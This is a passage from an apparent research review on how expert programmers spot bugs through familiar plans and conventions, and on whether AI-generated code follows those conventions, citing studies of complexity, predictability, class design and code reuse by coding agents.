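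If experts find bugs by comparing code with familiar plans, making the plans easier to see should help them. The psychologists David Gilmore and Thomas Green tested this in 1988 by giving programmers listings in which colours showed which lines belonged to the same plan. The colours helped experienced Pascal programmers, but only with tasks that involved plans, and didn't help experienced BASIC programmers with any task.

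Gilmore and Green concluded that the plans Pascal programmers use don't carry over to every language, so plans can't be the underlying structure of every programming problem. They thought Pascal's notation made the purpose of a line easier to recognise than BASIC's did. However, their Pascal programmers studied computer science and their BASIC programmers studied engineering, so the two groups had probably learned to program differently.

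### Does training explain who uses plans?

Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructing and the development of expertise in computer programming*, tested whether training could explain the difference by comparing two groups of 36 students, all with at least 18 months' experience of BASIC. One group studied computer science and had taken a two-term course in program design, which taught them to break problems into parts but didn't teach plans directly. The other group studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no design training.

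The students looked for three kinds of bug in short programs that each contained two bugs. In one of Davies's examples, a program that averages numbers, typing `Sun` instead of `Sum` is a surface bug, and sending the program to the wrong line is a control bug. Writing `Sum = Sum + Count` is a plan bug, because the running total should add the number just read, not the count. Some students saw plain listings, some saw indentation marking the loops and branches, and some saw colours marking the plans. They had 1.4 minutes to find the bugs in a program and five minutes to correct them.

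Overall, students with design training found and corrected 56 per cent of the bugs, about the same as the 54 per cent for those without it. But the design-trained students did better on plan bugs and gained more from the colours, while the others did better on surface and control bugs. Davies argued that if plans defined expertise, people who were equally good at debugging should have used plans to the same extent. He also concluded that BASIC programmers can benefit from seeing the plans if they have learned program design.

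This is a good objection to the idea that expertise is just knowing plans, but the equal scores depend partly on the bugs Davies chose. He used ten of each kind, so the design-trained students' lead on plan bugs roughly cancelled their deficit on the others. A different proportion of plan bugs would have put them ahead or behind. Davies suggested that surface and control bugs may be more common in real programs, in which case design training might do some harm. The short time limit may also have forced students to choose which bugs to look for.

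The colours also did not clearly help in the way plan theory suggests. If they work by exposing a broken plan, they should help design-trained students most with plan bugs. Davies found no such interaction between training, type of bug and type of highlighting.

Students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the computer science students may have differed from the others in more than design training. Davies partly addressed this in a second experiment, which tested 48 first-year students before and after some of them took an optional design course. The students studied a BASIC averaging program for two minutes and then typed what they remembered. Half saw a conventional version, and half saw one with the unusual starting values −99999 and −1.

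Before the design course, the two groups did not differ reliably in how the program's version affected their recall of the lines that carried the plans. Five months later, the students who had taken the design course recalled more of these lines from the conventional program than the others did. Both groups had taken the same programming course in the meantime and scored about the same on its debugging test. Students chose for themselves whether to study design, but the comparison over time makes it more likely that the training mattered.

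### Telling odd code from faulty code

Davies's third experiment comes closer to testing whether experts notice departures from convention. It compared three groups of 15 participants. The novices had about two months' experience of Pascal, the intermediates had completed a nine-month course, and the experts were programmers or teachers who had used Pascal regularly for more than two years. Each program had a gap, and participants ranked three possible fragments to fill it from best to worst.

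In one set of programs, one of the three fragments followed a plan and the other two broke it. In the other set, one followed a rule of discourse and two broke it. The table shows an example from each set.

| Program | Fragment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | Makes a number positive if it is negative | Works, and follows the plan |
| Square root | Does the same, but first sets the number to 0 for no reason | Works, but looks odd |
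| Square root | Makes a number negative if it is positive | Fails for every number except 0 |
| Largest number | Starts `Max` at 0 and keeps any larger number | Works, and `Max` describes the result |
| Largest number | Starts `Max` at 999999 and keeps any smaller number | Finds the smallest number, under a misleading name |
| Largest number | Starts `Max` at 0 and replaces it only with an equal number | Always prints 0 |

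The unconventional fragments, which Davies calls violations, include both bugs and working code that most programmers wouldn't write. Rejecting a square-root program that fails on almost every number shows that a reader can find an error, but rejecting one with a pointless extra line may only show that the reader prefers tidy code. Davies's statistical comparisons don't separate finding errors from preferring tidy code.

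On the plan problems, experts and intermediates ranked first the fragment that followed the plan about equally often, while novices had no clear preference. Experts were the fastest and novices the slowest. On the problems about rules of discourse, experts chose the conventional fragment more often than intermediates and novices did. Experts were also faster than the other two groups, which took about the same time.

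Davies concluded that programmers learn plans fairly early and later learn how to choose between them and apply them. His discussion overstates the evidence by describing intermediates as having no particular preference for fragments that followed the rules of discourse. His results show that they did prefer these fragments, but less strongly than the experts did. Sensitivity to these rules therefore seems to grow gradually.

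The statistics also contain errors. A comparison between three groups totalling 45 people should have 42 degrees of freedom, but Davies reports 28, which would be right if the same 15 people had been in all three groups. He also reports that the groups differed significantly in how often they chose fragments overall, which is impossible if everyone made exactly one first choice for each program. The difference between novices and experts fits other research, but the difference between intermediates and experts needs a better test.

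Participants also saw the conventional fragment beside the alternatives and knew they had to choose. People checking real work usually lack this advantage. A reader who sees only the misleadingly named `Max` has to notice the problem unprompted.

### How expectations can hide an error

Readers who recognise a pattern may stop looking before they reach the detail that doesn't fit. In the fill-in experiments, for example, experts tended to supply the line that fitted a familiar plan even when the program didn't follow that plan. Several other studies help explain how this could happen when people look for errors.

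Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read a program that searched a sorted list. The nine novices, who had taken one semester of programming, looked at the different parts of the program fairly evenly. The more experienced readers concentrated on the parts that were most useful for working out what the program did. This is usually efficient, but it could lead them to miss an error in a line that looks routine. Crosby and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their experiment can't show how often that happens.

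Experienced readers also lose some of their advantage when a programmer disguises a beacon. Davies describes a 1989 experiment in which Susan Wiedenbeck and Jean Scholtz showed people a program that sorts numbers. The usual beacon for sorting is a group of lines that swaps two values. One version of the program had these lines in their standard form, while the other copied the values into a second list and back, which had the same effect but looked unfamiliar.

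The advanced readers were better than the novices at saying what the program did, mainly because they did so well on the standard version. Readers were less confident about the disguised version, so they had some sense they might have misunderstood it. Recall of the swap fell from 67 to 40 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A misleading beacon could do more harm than a disguised one, because it gives readers a reason to be confident. Wiedenbeck also put a beacon in a program where it didn't belong, which led readers to misidentify what the program did. The false beacon was not itself a bug, but someone who wrongly thinks a program sorts a list will look for sorting mistakes and may judge correct lines by the wrong purpose.

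Musicians can make a similar mistake. In the 1970s John Sloboda asked pianists to play from scores with deliberate misprints, and they often played the correct notes instead of the printed ones. This helps in a performance, because the audience hears the music the composer intended, but a proofreader who did the same would leave the error on the page. Beginners who read note by note might be more likely to play the misprint, but they might not know enough to hear that it was wrong.

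### When the parts of a plan lie far apart

A line of code can look ordinary and still mislead the reader, because its purpose depends on lines elsewhere. Letovsky and Soloway, in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, call a plan delocalised when its lines are scattered through a program. They watched six professional programmers try to add a feature to a program of about 300 lines that stored names, addresses and phone numbers. Four were experts with three to 20 years' experience and two were more junior. The feature had to restore a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session. Only three of the six finished within 90 minutes.

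One programmer modeled the new restore routine on the existing delete routine, which contained the line `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1`. According to the documentation, `NCHNGE` held the number of changes to the database. The programmer wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, decided that it probably was, and copied the line.

This reading was wrong, though sensible given the line and its documentation. When the user finished, a distant part of the program checked `NCHNGE` to determine whether to save the database again. Restoring a deleted record undoes a change, so the new routine should have subtracted 1. If a user deletes one record and then restores it, the count should go from 0 to 1 and back to 0, leaving nothing to save. With the copied line, the count reaches 2 and the program saves the database unnecessarily.

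Another line in the delete routine, `IREC = 0`, was harder to interpret. `IREC` held the position of the current record, or 0 if there wasn't one. Four of the six programmers visibly reacted to it. One was confused, followed the variable through the rest of the program and found out what the line did. A more experienced programmer immediately decided that the line was there because the record no longer existed.

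The explanation fitted the documentation, but the line had a different purpose. When a user gave two commands in a row about the same person, the program normally saved time by reusing the record's position. Setting `IREC` to 0 stopped it from doing this after a deletion. Because the experienced programmer missed this, his version searched the whole database again whenever a user restored a record right after deleting it.

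In this case the more confused reader learned more, because his confusion made him investigate. This compares only two people, and Letovsky and Soloway included no beginners, so they could not measure an expert advantage. The mistakes also made the program slower without making its results wrong. But the mistakes show that several years of experience don't prevent a reader from accepting a plausible local explanation, even in a program that some participants considered better documented than average.

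Almost all the participants also overlooked three lines and two variables that the program didn't need. The variables stored the previous record's name and position, which the program could have got from information it already had. Each line made sense on its own, so a reader had to compare distant parts of the program to see that the lines were unnecessary.

Letovsky and Soloway recommended documenting what a variable is for as well as what it contains. A note on `NCHNGE` saying that the program uses the count to decide whether to save the database would probably have prevented the first mistake. For `IREC`, they suggested a comment beside the one line that used it for a different purpose. They based these recommendations on the failures they had seen and did not test them in a further experiment.

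### Brain responses to invalid and unusual code

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity can show whether readers react to an odd detail before anyone asks them about it. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, recorded this activity in people who knew at least some Python. They analysed results from 45 readers, whose skill they measured with a 72-question test.

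A typical trial began with a list of pets, followed by a line of code that appeared one piece at a time. The line could be normal, such as `for animal in pets`, or use a valid but implausible variable name, such as `for fruit in pets`. It could also break Python's rules, as `for "animal" in pets` does, or combine both problems. After each line, readers said whether it was acceptable by their own definition.

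Code that broke the rules produced a stronger brain response between 500 and 800 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Grammatical errors produce a similar response in studies of ordinary language. The difference between invalid and valid code averaged about 3 microvolts and grew with skill. Kuo and Prat estimated it at about 4 microvolts for a reader one standard deviation above average skill and about 2 for a reader one standard deviation below.

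Implausible names produced an earlier response, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, like the response to a word that doesn't fit the meaning of a sentence. Kuo and Prat found no evidence that this response varied with skill. Beginners know that a dog isn't a fruit, so they don't need programming experience to find the name surprising.

The readers' judgements differed more clearly by skill. The table shows how much each problem reduced the percentage of lines that readers accepted, as estimated by Kuo and Prat's statistical model.

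| Reader's skill | Drop for invalid code | Drop for implausible names |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 28 points | 17 points |
| Average | 51 points | 12 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 73 points | 6 points |

Skilled readers rejected invalid code much more consistently than less skilled readers did. They also tended to be more tolerant of strange names, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). Accepting `for fruit in pets` isn't necessarily a mistake, because the code works. Skilled readers may have noticed the name and decided that it didn't matter. That tolerance could be a problem if a strange name meant that the programmer had used the wrong variable.

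Skill therefore made the clearest difference to a kind of error that programmers rarely need to find unaided. Python cannot run a line like `for "animal" in pets`, but it can run a program with a plausible, incorrect starting value. The task also differed from normal reading because each piece of code stayed on the screen for 0.7 seconds and readers could not look back at earlier parts of the line.

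The experiment in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* avoided this problem by combining brain recordings with eye tracking. Its 24 participants read whole pieces of Java code at their own pace and worked out the result. Half contained an atom of confusion, such as misleading indentation. A mistake in indentation once contributed to a serious security flaw in Apple's iOS.

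Confusing code produced a stronger brain response at the front of the head than clear code did, from about 390 to 660 milliseconds after readers first looked at the critical part. Words that are unexpected but still make sense produce a similar response in ordinary language. This suggests that readers' brains registered something unusual in the code, but the readers still answered correctly for only 70 per cent of the confusing pieces, compared with 88 per cent of the clear ones.

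Readers often failed to realise that they had misunderstood. They rated 86 per cent of the clear pieces and 82 per cent of the confusing ones as easy, so their ratings fell much less than their accuracy. They got only 70 per cent of the confusing pieces right, so they must have rated at least 12 per cent as easy but answered them wrongly. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience. The researchers did not compare levels of skill, and they left expert developers to future studies.

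## Does AI-generated code follow the conventions experts rely on?

AI-generated code usually follows conventions at the scale of a line or a few lines. Coding agents, AI systems that read and edit a project's files themselves, also tend to copy the style of the files they are working on. AI code departs from convention more often in larger structures. Agents often write functions that duplicate ones already in the project, and in one Java assignment AI models left out classes that most students included. Researchers have mostly measured the predictability, size and style of AI code, so we know less about whether it combines programming plans in the usual ways.

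### How surprising is a line of code?

A language model gives every possible next token (a name, number or symbol) a probability, based on the tokens before it. The less likely the token that actually comes next, the more it surprises the model. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over a whole text. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) gives the formula, which with base-2 logarithms produces an answer in bits:

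H = −(1/N) × Σ log<sub>2</sub> p(t<sub>i</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to token i based on the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/128 adds 7 bits.

The table applies the formula to two ways of starting a counter. The probabilities are invented, and −1 counts as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

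| Line | `Count` | `:=` | Starting value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Count := 0` | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1 bit |
| `Count := -1` | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1/128 (7 bits) | 3 bits |

Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely choices, 2<sup>H</sup>. It is 2 for the first line and 8 for the second.

In 2012 Hindle and colleagues found that code is even more predictable than ordinary text, a property researchers call naturalness. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) describes this result and a 2016 study in which Ray and colleagues found that buggy code was less predictable than other code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites work by Goodkind and Bicknell in which a token's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, predicted how long people took to read it.

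An average can hide a single important detail. The unexpected starting value of −1 adds 6 bits to the total for its line, but it would raise the average for a 60-token program by only 0.1 bits. In the odd averaging program, 41 of 44 advanced students got that starting value wrong.

### Human and AI versions of the same functions

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects. They compared each function with three AI-generated versions. The models wrote these from a short description of the function, usually with its name and parameters. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote one version in all three languages, and the third came from GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and from gpt-oss-20B for C.

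The table shows averages per function, with the three AI models combined. The number of paths is cyclomatic complexity, roughly one more than the number of decision points in a function.

| Measure | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, human | 12.8 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| Lines, AI | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Paths, human | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Paths, AI | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about 60 per cent as many paths. Each model also used fewer different tokens across all its functions, averaging 85 to 88 per cent as many as the human programmers.

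To measure predictability, Improta and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each token from the five before it. They trained it on nine tenths of each author's code and tested it on the rest, treating all the human programmers as one author. DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in every language, at 4.31 bits per token in Python compared with 5.06 for human code. But GPT-3.5's Python was less predictable than human code, at 5.26 bits, and Qwen's C was about as predictable as human C.

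These exceptions came from the names. When the researchers replaced every name and value with a label for its role, such as "variable" or "function", code from every AI model became more predictable than human code in all three languages. In Python, human code then averaged about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder. So the AI code had a more regular structure, even where its names were more varied. But giving every number the same label also hides the kind of detail that misled readers of the averaging program, such as whether a counter starts at 0 or 1.

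### Why human code is harder to predict from AI code

Improta and colleagues also tested each statistical model on code from the other source, human or AI. The models trained on AI code predicted human code poorly, with perplexities just under 90 for Python, between 45 and 55 for Java, and between 96 and 143 for C. A model trained on human code had perplexities of about 33, 20 and 24 on new human code. Perplexity increased much less when models trained on human code predicted AI code.

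This is what we'd expect if AI code mostly uses the same forms as human code, but fewer of them. Suppose people write a step in its usual form 90 per cent of the time and in a rarer form the other 10 per cent, while an AI model uses the usual form 99 per cent of the time. A reader who had learned the human frequencies would average 0.18 bits of surprise per step on the AI code. A reader who had learned the AI frequencies would average 0.68 bits on the human code, mainly because they would expect the rarer form only 1 per cent of the time.

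The researchers then grouped the human and AI coders by how many extra bits each one's model needed for another's code compared with its own. In every language, the first split separated the humans from all the AI models. AI code therefore resembles other AI code more than it resembles human code, but a model trained only on human code can still predict it fairly well.

An expert who learned from human code resembles that model, which suggests that short stretches of AI code should look familiar. The comparison is limited because experts also use plans whose parts may be many lines apart, while the statistical model used at most the five preceding tokens.

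Predictable code can also break conventions. Readers normally assume that a function's parameters affect what it does. In C, an automatic checker found 17,435 unused parameters in the human functions, 22,567 in gpt-oss's, 52,932 in Qwen's and 87,606 in DeepSeek-Coder's. People broke other conventions more often. In Python, an underscore at the start of a name means programmers shouldn't use it outside its class. The human functions broke this convention about 202,000 times, compared with 106,000 for Qwen's and 7,000 for GPT-3.5's. Human programmers often do this deliberately in large projects, whereas the AI models were writing standalone functions.

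All four AI models in this comparison are now outdated, and at least one of the main findings holds up poorly for a newer model. Improta and colleagues ran a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had produced faulty code for them. Its functions averaged 99 per cent of the length of the human ones in Python, 95 per cent in Java and 79 per cent in C. Its code also had much the same kinds of defects as human code. The researchers did not report how predictable its code was, so we don't know whether newer models still write in a more regular style than people do.

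### Why some studies find AI code more complex

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, found the opposite for Python. They asked eleven AI models to solve 200 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, 32 times each, and compared the results with solutions people had submitted before 2020. All eleven models wrote Python with more paths than the human solutions had, but in C and C++ all but one wrote code with fewer. Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, cite a study by Licorish and colleagues in which GPT-4's Python tended to be more complex than human Python on 72 software-engineering tasks.

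Differences between AI models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both large comparisons included the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Its Python was simpler than human code from GitHub but more complex than human code from Codeforces.

A more likely reason the studies disagree is that their tasks differ. Contest problems are fully specified, and contestants have good reason to write short code quickly. Over the years, a function on GitHub may have gained error handling and special cases that aren't in its one-line description, so an AI model working from that description would leave them out. If so, the studies disagree largely because people write differently in the two settings.

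The language matters too, since Xu and colleagues got different results for Python and C++ on the same problems. The human side of the comparison may again be the reason, because contestants who choose Python may differ as programmers from those who choose C++. Newer models do sometimes write longer code. When Improta and colleagues gave gpt-oss 1,000 of GPT-3.5's tasks in Python and 1,000 in Java, it wrote longer functions in both languages.

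A model's style also depends on its instructions. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, also since replaced by newer models, to write a small Python tool in 160 separate sessions. With no guidance on style, it wrote long code with elaborate documentation and safety checks that the task didn't require. Bohr got shorter code by asking for the minimum that works, showing the model two concise examples, or both, and nearly all of the shorter code still worked. A finding that AI code is simpler or more complex than human code therefore means little without details of the task, language, model and prompt.

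The evidence on names is more consistent. Xu and colleagues found that AI models prefer longer names and tend to join words with underscores, as in `max_length`, the recommended style for Python functions and variables. They also found this style becoming more common in GitHub projects linked to scientific papers, rising from 40.7 per cent of Python function names in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. AI may be speeding this up, although some of the trends they measured began before people used AI to write code. If programmers are picking up habits from AI models, human and AI style could each move closer to the other.

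### Ordinary lines in an unusual arrangement

A program can be hard for an expert to follow even when every line is ordinary. Readers of the odd averaging program can at least notice its strange starting value. Suppose another version starts the sum and the count at 0, includes every input in both, even the end marker 99999, and corrects them after the loop with `Sum := Sum - 99999` and `Count := Count - 1`. With the inputs 10, 20 and 99999, the loop ends with a sum of 100,029 and a count of 3. The last two lines reduce these to 30 and 2, and the program correctly prints 15.

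Programmers often write lines like `Count := Count - 1`, so a model that looks back only five tokens would not give this one a very low probability. But an expert expects a counter to hold the right number when its loop ends. Here the loop looks like a bug when read alone, and deleting the seemingly unnecessary subtraction would create a real one. The program is unusual in how its plans fit together, which cross-entropy over short stretches of code can't detect. A model that reads the whole program might give the line a lower probability, but this would still contribute only a small part of the average cross-entropy.

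Researchers could measure whether AI code is plan-like by listing the usual plans for a task and counting how often people and AI models use each one. Xu and colleagues did something similar with problems from Codeforces, which labels each problem with the algorithms it calls for. They checked whether models mentioned those algorithms in their reasoning before writing code, and the models did not always mention them. But a different algorithm may be just as familiar to an expert, so this result is little evidence of whether the programs were unusual.

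### Harder problems and larger designs

AI code may depart further from human habits when a task requires more decisions. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared human Python solutions with GPT-4o's on introductory, interview and competition problems. An automatic checker found fewer bugs in GPT-4o's code at every level, but on competition problems it rated a larger share of the maintainability issues in GPT-4o's code "critical". The published percentages imply about 67 critical issues out of 289 (23 per cent) when GPT-4o had no examples to follow, compared with 45 out of 367 (12 per cent) in the human code.

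This is weak evidence of badly structured code. The checker's "critical" category includes trivial faults, and the example the researchers print is an unused import in a human solution. The researchers also ran 15 of the solutions GPT-4o had written without examples. Only about half worked, and some contained fixed input values instead of reading them from the user. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better.

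Zhang and colleagues studied the design of whole programs, using a university assignment to write the board game Kalah in Java. In Kalah, players move seeds between small pits called houses and collect them in larger pits called stores. Object-oriented programmers usually give each important concept in a problem its own class, which holds its data and the operations on it. From the assignment's requirements, the researchers identified six concepts that a program could represent as classes: board, game, player, pit, house and store.

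They collected 93 student projects from 2021, before AI coding tools were widely available, and 57 from 2024. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write the game 90 times, with instructions to base the classes on the concepts in the requirements. They kept only the projects that passed all 19 tests. The table shows the results.

| Author | Concepts with their own class (median, of 6) | Projects with a class for houses |
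|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 5 | 78% |
| Students, 2024 | 4 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0% |

The AI projects also tended to put more of their code into a single class. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had no design guidance, its typical project put the whole game into one class. An expert looking in such a program for the code that handles stores would not find it where object-oriented convention suggests.

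But the AI programs had fewer faults by some other measures, and keeping the seeds in a list of numbers is also a workable and familiar plan. The students were taking a course on maintainable software, so they may have created more classes than most programmers would. The experiment covers only one game. Its models date from 2025 and early 2026, which makes them much more recent than those in the large comparisons of single functions, though newer ones have since replaced them.

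### Do agents follow a project's own conventions?

Every software project develops its own conventions, and an expert who knows the project relies on them as well as on general ones. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow such project conventions. They had agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol add a feature to a small task-management web application. In each test, the agent chose between two forms that worked equally well, such as naming a field `completed` or `is_completed`, or sending an identifier as the number 1 or the text "1".

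When the project contained no examples to follow, the agents chose the same form in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing files used the opposite form, the agents used that form too in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions for these trials told the agents to follow existing conventions. In four real open-source projects, where the researchers had rewritten parts of the existing code to use one form or the other, the agents usually followed the conventions without being told to. For one choice, they matched the nearby code in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify, and for another, in 355 of 417.

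Some files influenced the agents much more than others. When the three files dealing with tasks used the less usual form, the agents adopted it 96 per cent of the time. When it appeared only in three similar files dealing with projects, they adopted it 4 per cent of the time. Sometimes it also mattered which task files used the form. When two of the three did, GPT-6 Sol adopted it in none of 15 trials or in all 15, depending on which two.

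Agents will therefore preserve a local habit even if the rest of the project differs, and presumably even if the habit is bad. An expert who knows the nearby files should find the new code familiar, but one who knows the rest of the project may not. The most reliable way to change the agents' behaviour was to write down a rule and say that it took priority over existing code, which worked in 59 of 60 trials. Only showing an example of the desired form worked in 38 of 60.

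Most programmers would recognise both forms in each test. The experiment therefore shows that agents are good at choosing between familiar forms, but it doesn't test whether they sometimes invent unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues also didn't give the same tasks to people, who may be just as inconsistent across a project.

### Do agents reuse existing functions?

Programmers normally put a repeated job into one function and call it wherever they need it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested whether coding agents do the same. They gave agents 75 series of five tasks in established Python projects, and each agent built on its own earlier work. The agents used four models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3.

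For each task, the researchers had a reference solution that called certain existing functions. Agents called 49 to 76 per cent of these functions when they came with the project, and 67 to 86 per cent when the agents had written them in earlier tasks, depending on the model and the software that ran it. The agents had opened the code of nearly all their own functions, so they weren't failing to find them. Their reuse of their own functions fell from 84 per cent on the second task to 69 per cent on the fifth.

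Some of the agents' new code also repeated the logic of functions they could have called. This had happened in 13.8 per cent of the series by the end of the first task and in 50.8 per cent by the end of the fifth, while the share of tests that the code passed barely changed. Once a series contained a duplicate, it was counted from then on, so the figure could have risen this much even if agents didn't duplicate code more often in later tasks. If they had a constant 13.8 per cent chance of doing so in each task, about 52 per cent of the series (1 − 0.862<sup>5</sup>) would contain a duplicate by the end of the fifth.

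Each copy of a calculation may look conventional, but duplicating it breaks the convention, which experts rely on, of writing each calculation only once. A programmer who corrects an error in one copy may assume the job is done when another copy still has the same error.

This experiment had no human comparison either. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions, and a good programmer might have had reasons to solve some tasks differently. The agents' habits also depended on what they were told. Qwen3.7-plus reused 68 per cent of its own functions when it was given a list of them and asked to reuse them. It reused only 29 per cent when it was given their full code but not asked to reuse them, about the same as when it had no information about them.

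There is less evidence about unusual workarounds. Bohr describes a 2025 study by Chen and Jiang that compared agents' fixes for problems in real software with people's fixes. Even when an agent's fix passed the tests, it could make the code more complex or change more of it than necessary. This is a reason to check such fixes carefully, but it doesn't show how often agents solve a problem in a way that no experienced programmer would expect.

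### How training could pull in both directions

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in huge amounts of existing text and code. Improta and colleagues point out that this training objective is closely related to how researchers measure naturalness, because a model that predicts its training material well has low cross-entropy on it. This stage should therefore favour common forms. It may explain why AI code is so regular, since a model that usually picks likely continuations will seldom use the rarer forms people sometimes choose.

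Developers can then train a model further by rewarding it for code that passes tests. A test checks what a program does, not how it is written. Both versions of the averaging program print 15 for the inputs 10 and 20, so a reward based only on the output would treat them alike. If a model found an odd solution that worked, this training would make it more likely to write similar code again.

The experiments with agents show that tests can miss such differences, although they don't show the effect of training. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-plus three kinds of information about its earlier work. It passed 70 to 72 per cent of the tests in each case, but the share of series with duplicated logic, averaged over the five tasks, ranged from 47 to 71 per cent.

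Rewarding models for correct code could also indirectly encourage good habits, such as reusing existing code. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most existing code of the four models and completed the most tasks, while Qwen3.7-plus ranked last on both. Calling a function that already works may be an easier way to get the right answer than writing a new one. But with only four models, the pattern may only reflect that some models are more capable overall.

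To separate the two influences, researchers would need to compare a model before and after it was rewarded for passing tests, on tasks that have both a conventional and an unconventional solution. If the reward weakens the model's tendency to follow conventions, the later version should choose the unconventional solution more often, even when both versions pass the same number of tests.

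## Do experts keep their advantage when they check AI-generated code?

Skilled programmers still seem to find errors in AI-generated code faster than less skilled ones, but existing experiments can't show how much of their usual lead they keep. No experiment seems to have given experts and novices both conventional and unconventional AI code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (March 2025) noted that earlier studies had not thoroughly examined how expertise affects programmers' willingness to adopt AI code. Researchers have since tested beginners and professionals in separate studies, and the one experiment with a wide mix of skill wasn't designed to compare experts with novices.

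### Unusual code and misread details

Experts could lose their advantage in two ways. If AI code is unusual, it may match none of the plans they know, and they would have to work through it line by line as a novice does. If it looks ordinary but contains one wrong detail, they may recognise the plan and think they see the detail they expect. For example, if an AI model writes the usual averaging program but starts the count at 1, an expert who sees a sum, a count and a loop may assume the count starts at 0 and miss the error.

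To tell these problems apart, researchers could plant some errors in details that a familiar plan determines, such as a starting value, and others in details that no plan determines, such as a tax rate that differs from the one in the specification. The table uses invented numbers to show how far experts might lead novices in the percentage of errors they find.

| Situation | Wrong starting value | Wrong tax rate |
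|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, experts read every detail | 30 points | 30 points |
| Ordinary program, experts read in what they expect | 5 points | 30 points |
| Unusual program, experts have no plan to rely on | 10 points | 10 points |

Unusual code would shrink the experts' lead on every kind of error. If experts misread the code instead, they would keep most of their lead, but their misses would be concentrated where the code departs from the plan. Their lead on wrong starting values could also grow, because knowing a plan sometimes makes it easier to notice a broken one, as may have happened with readers of Vessey's sales report. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything odd will catch more errors but also reject correct lines such as `Count := -1`.

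### Finding errors in code made with AI

The closest experiment so far is in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant wrote one short method without AI, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical errors changed a number by one or reversed a condition. Participants knew there were errors to find, but couldn't run the code.

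| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants had rated their own programming proficiency from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 37 per cent less time per error. Someone who chose 5 would therefore need about 39 per cent as long as someone who chose 3 (0.627<sup>2</sup>). Among people with the same self-rating, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5 per cent more time per error, although this effect was not significant in a second analysis that left out the unseen code. Years of experience may be a poor measure of skill.

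These estimates combine all three kinds of code. Oertel and colleagues assumed that proficiency made the same proportional difference to each, so they couldn't test whether skilled programmers' lead was smaller on AI code. They also didn't report which errors people missed, so we can't tell whether skilled participants overlooked those inside familiar plans.

People remember their own work, so the difference between self-written and chatbot code is also not a clean measure of how the two are written. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent in the chatbot's. Code by another person would make a fairer comparison, but an AI model also wrote two of the three ready-made solutions. One participant found the ready-made code easier than the chatbot's and thought this was because a person had written it, when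 an AI model had.

In an exploratory analysis of the chatbot code alone, people who rated themselves more proficient with AI tools took longer to find each error, as did people who had kept more of the chatbot's code.

Some evidence suggests that AI code isn't generally harder for other programmers to work with. In a randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no reliable difference in how efficiently developers could extend code that others had written with or without AI assistance. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) also found AI code about as readable as human code overall, though it had different readability problems. If unfamiliar forms regularly left experts without usable plans, we might expect clearer differences. But a developer had worked on the code in the trial before others extended it, and an average could hide a few programs that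 are very hard to follow.

### Beginners who saw what they expected

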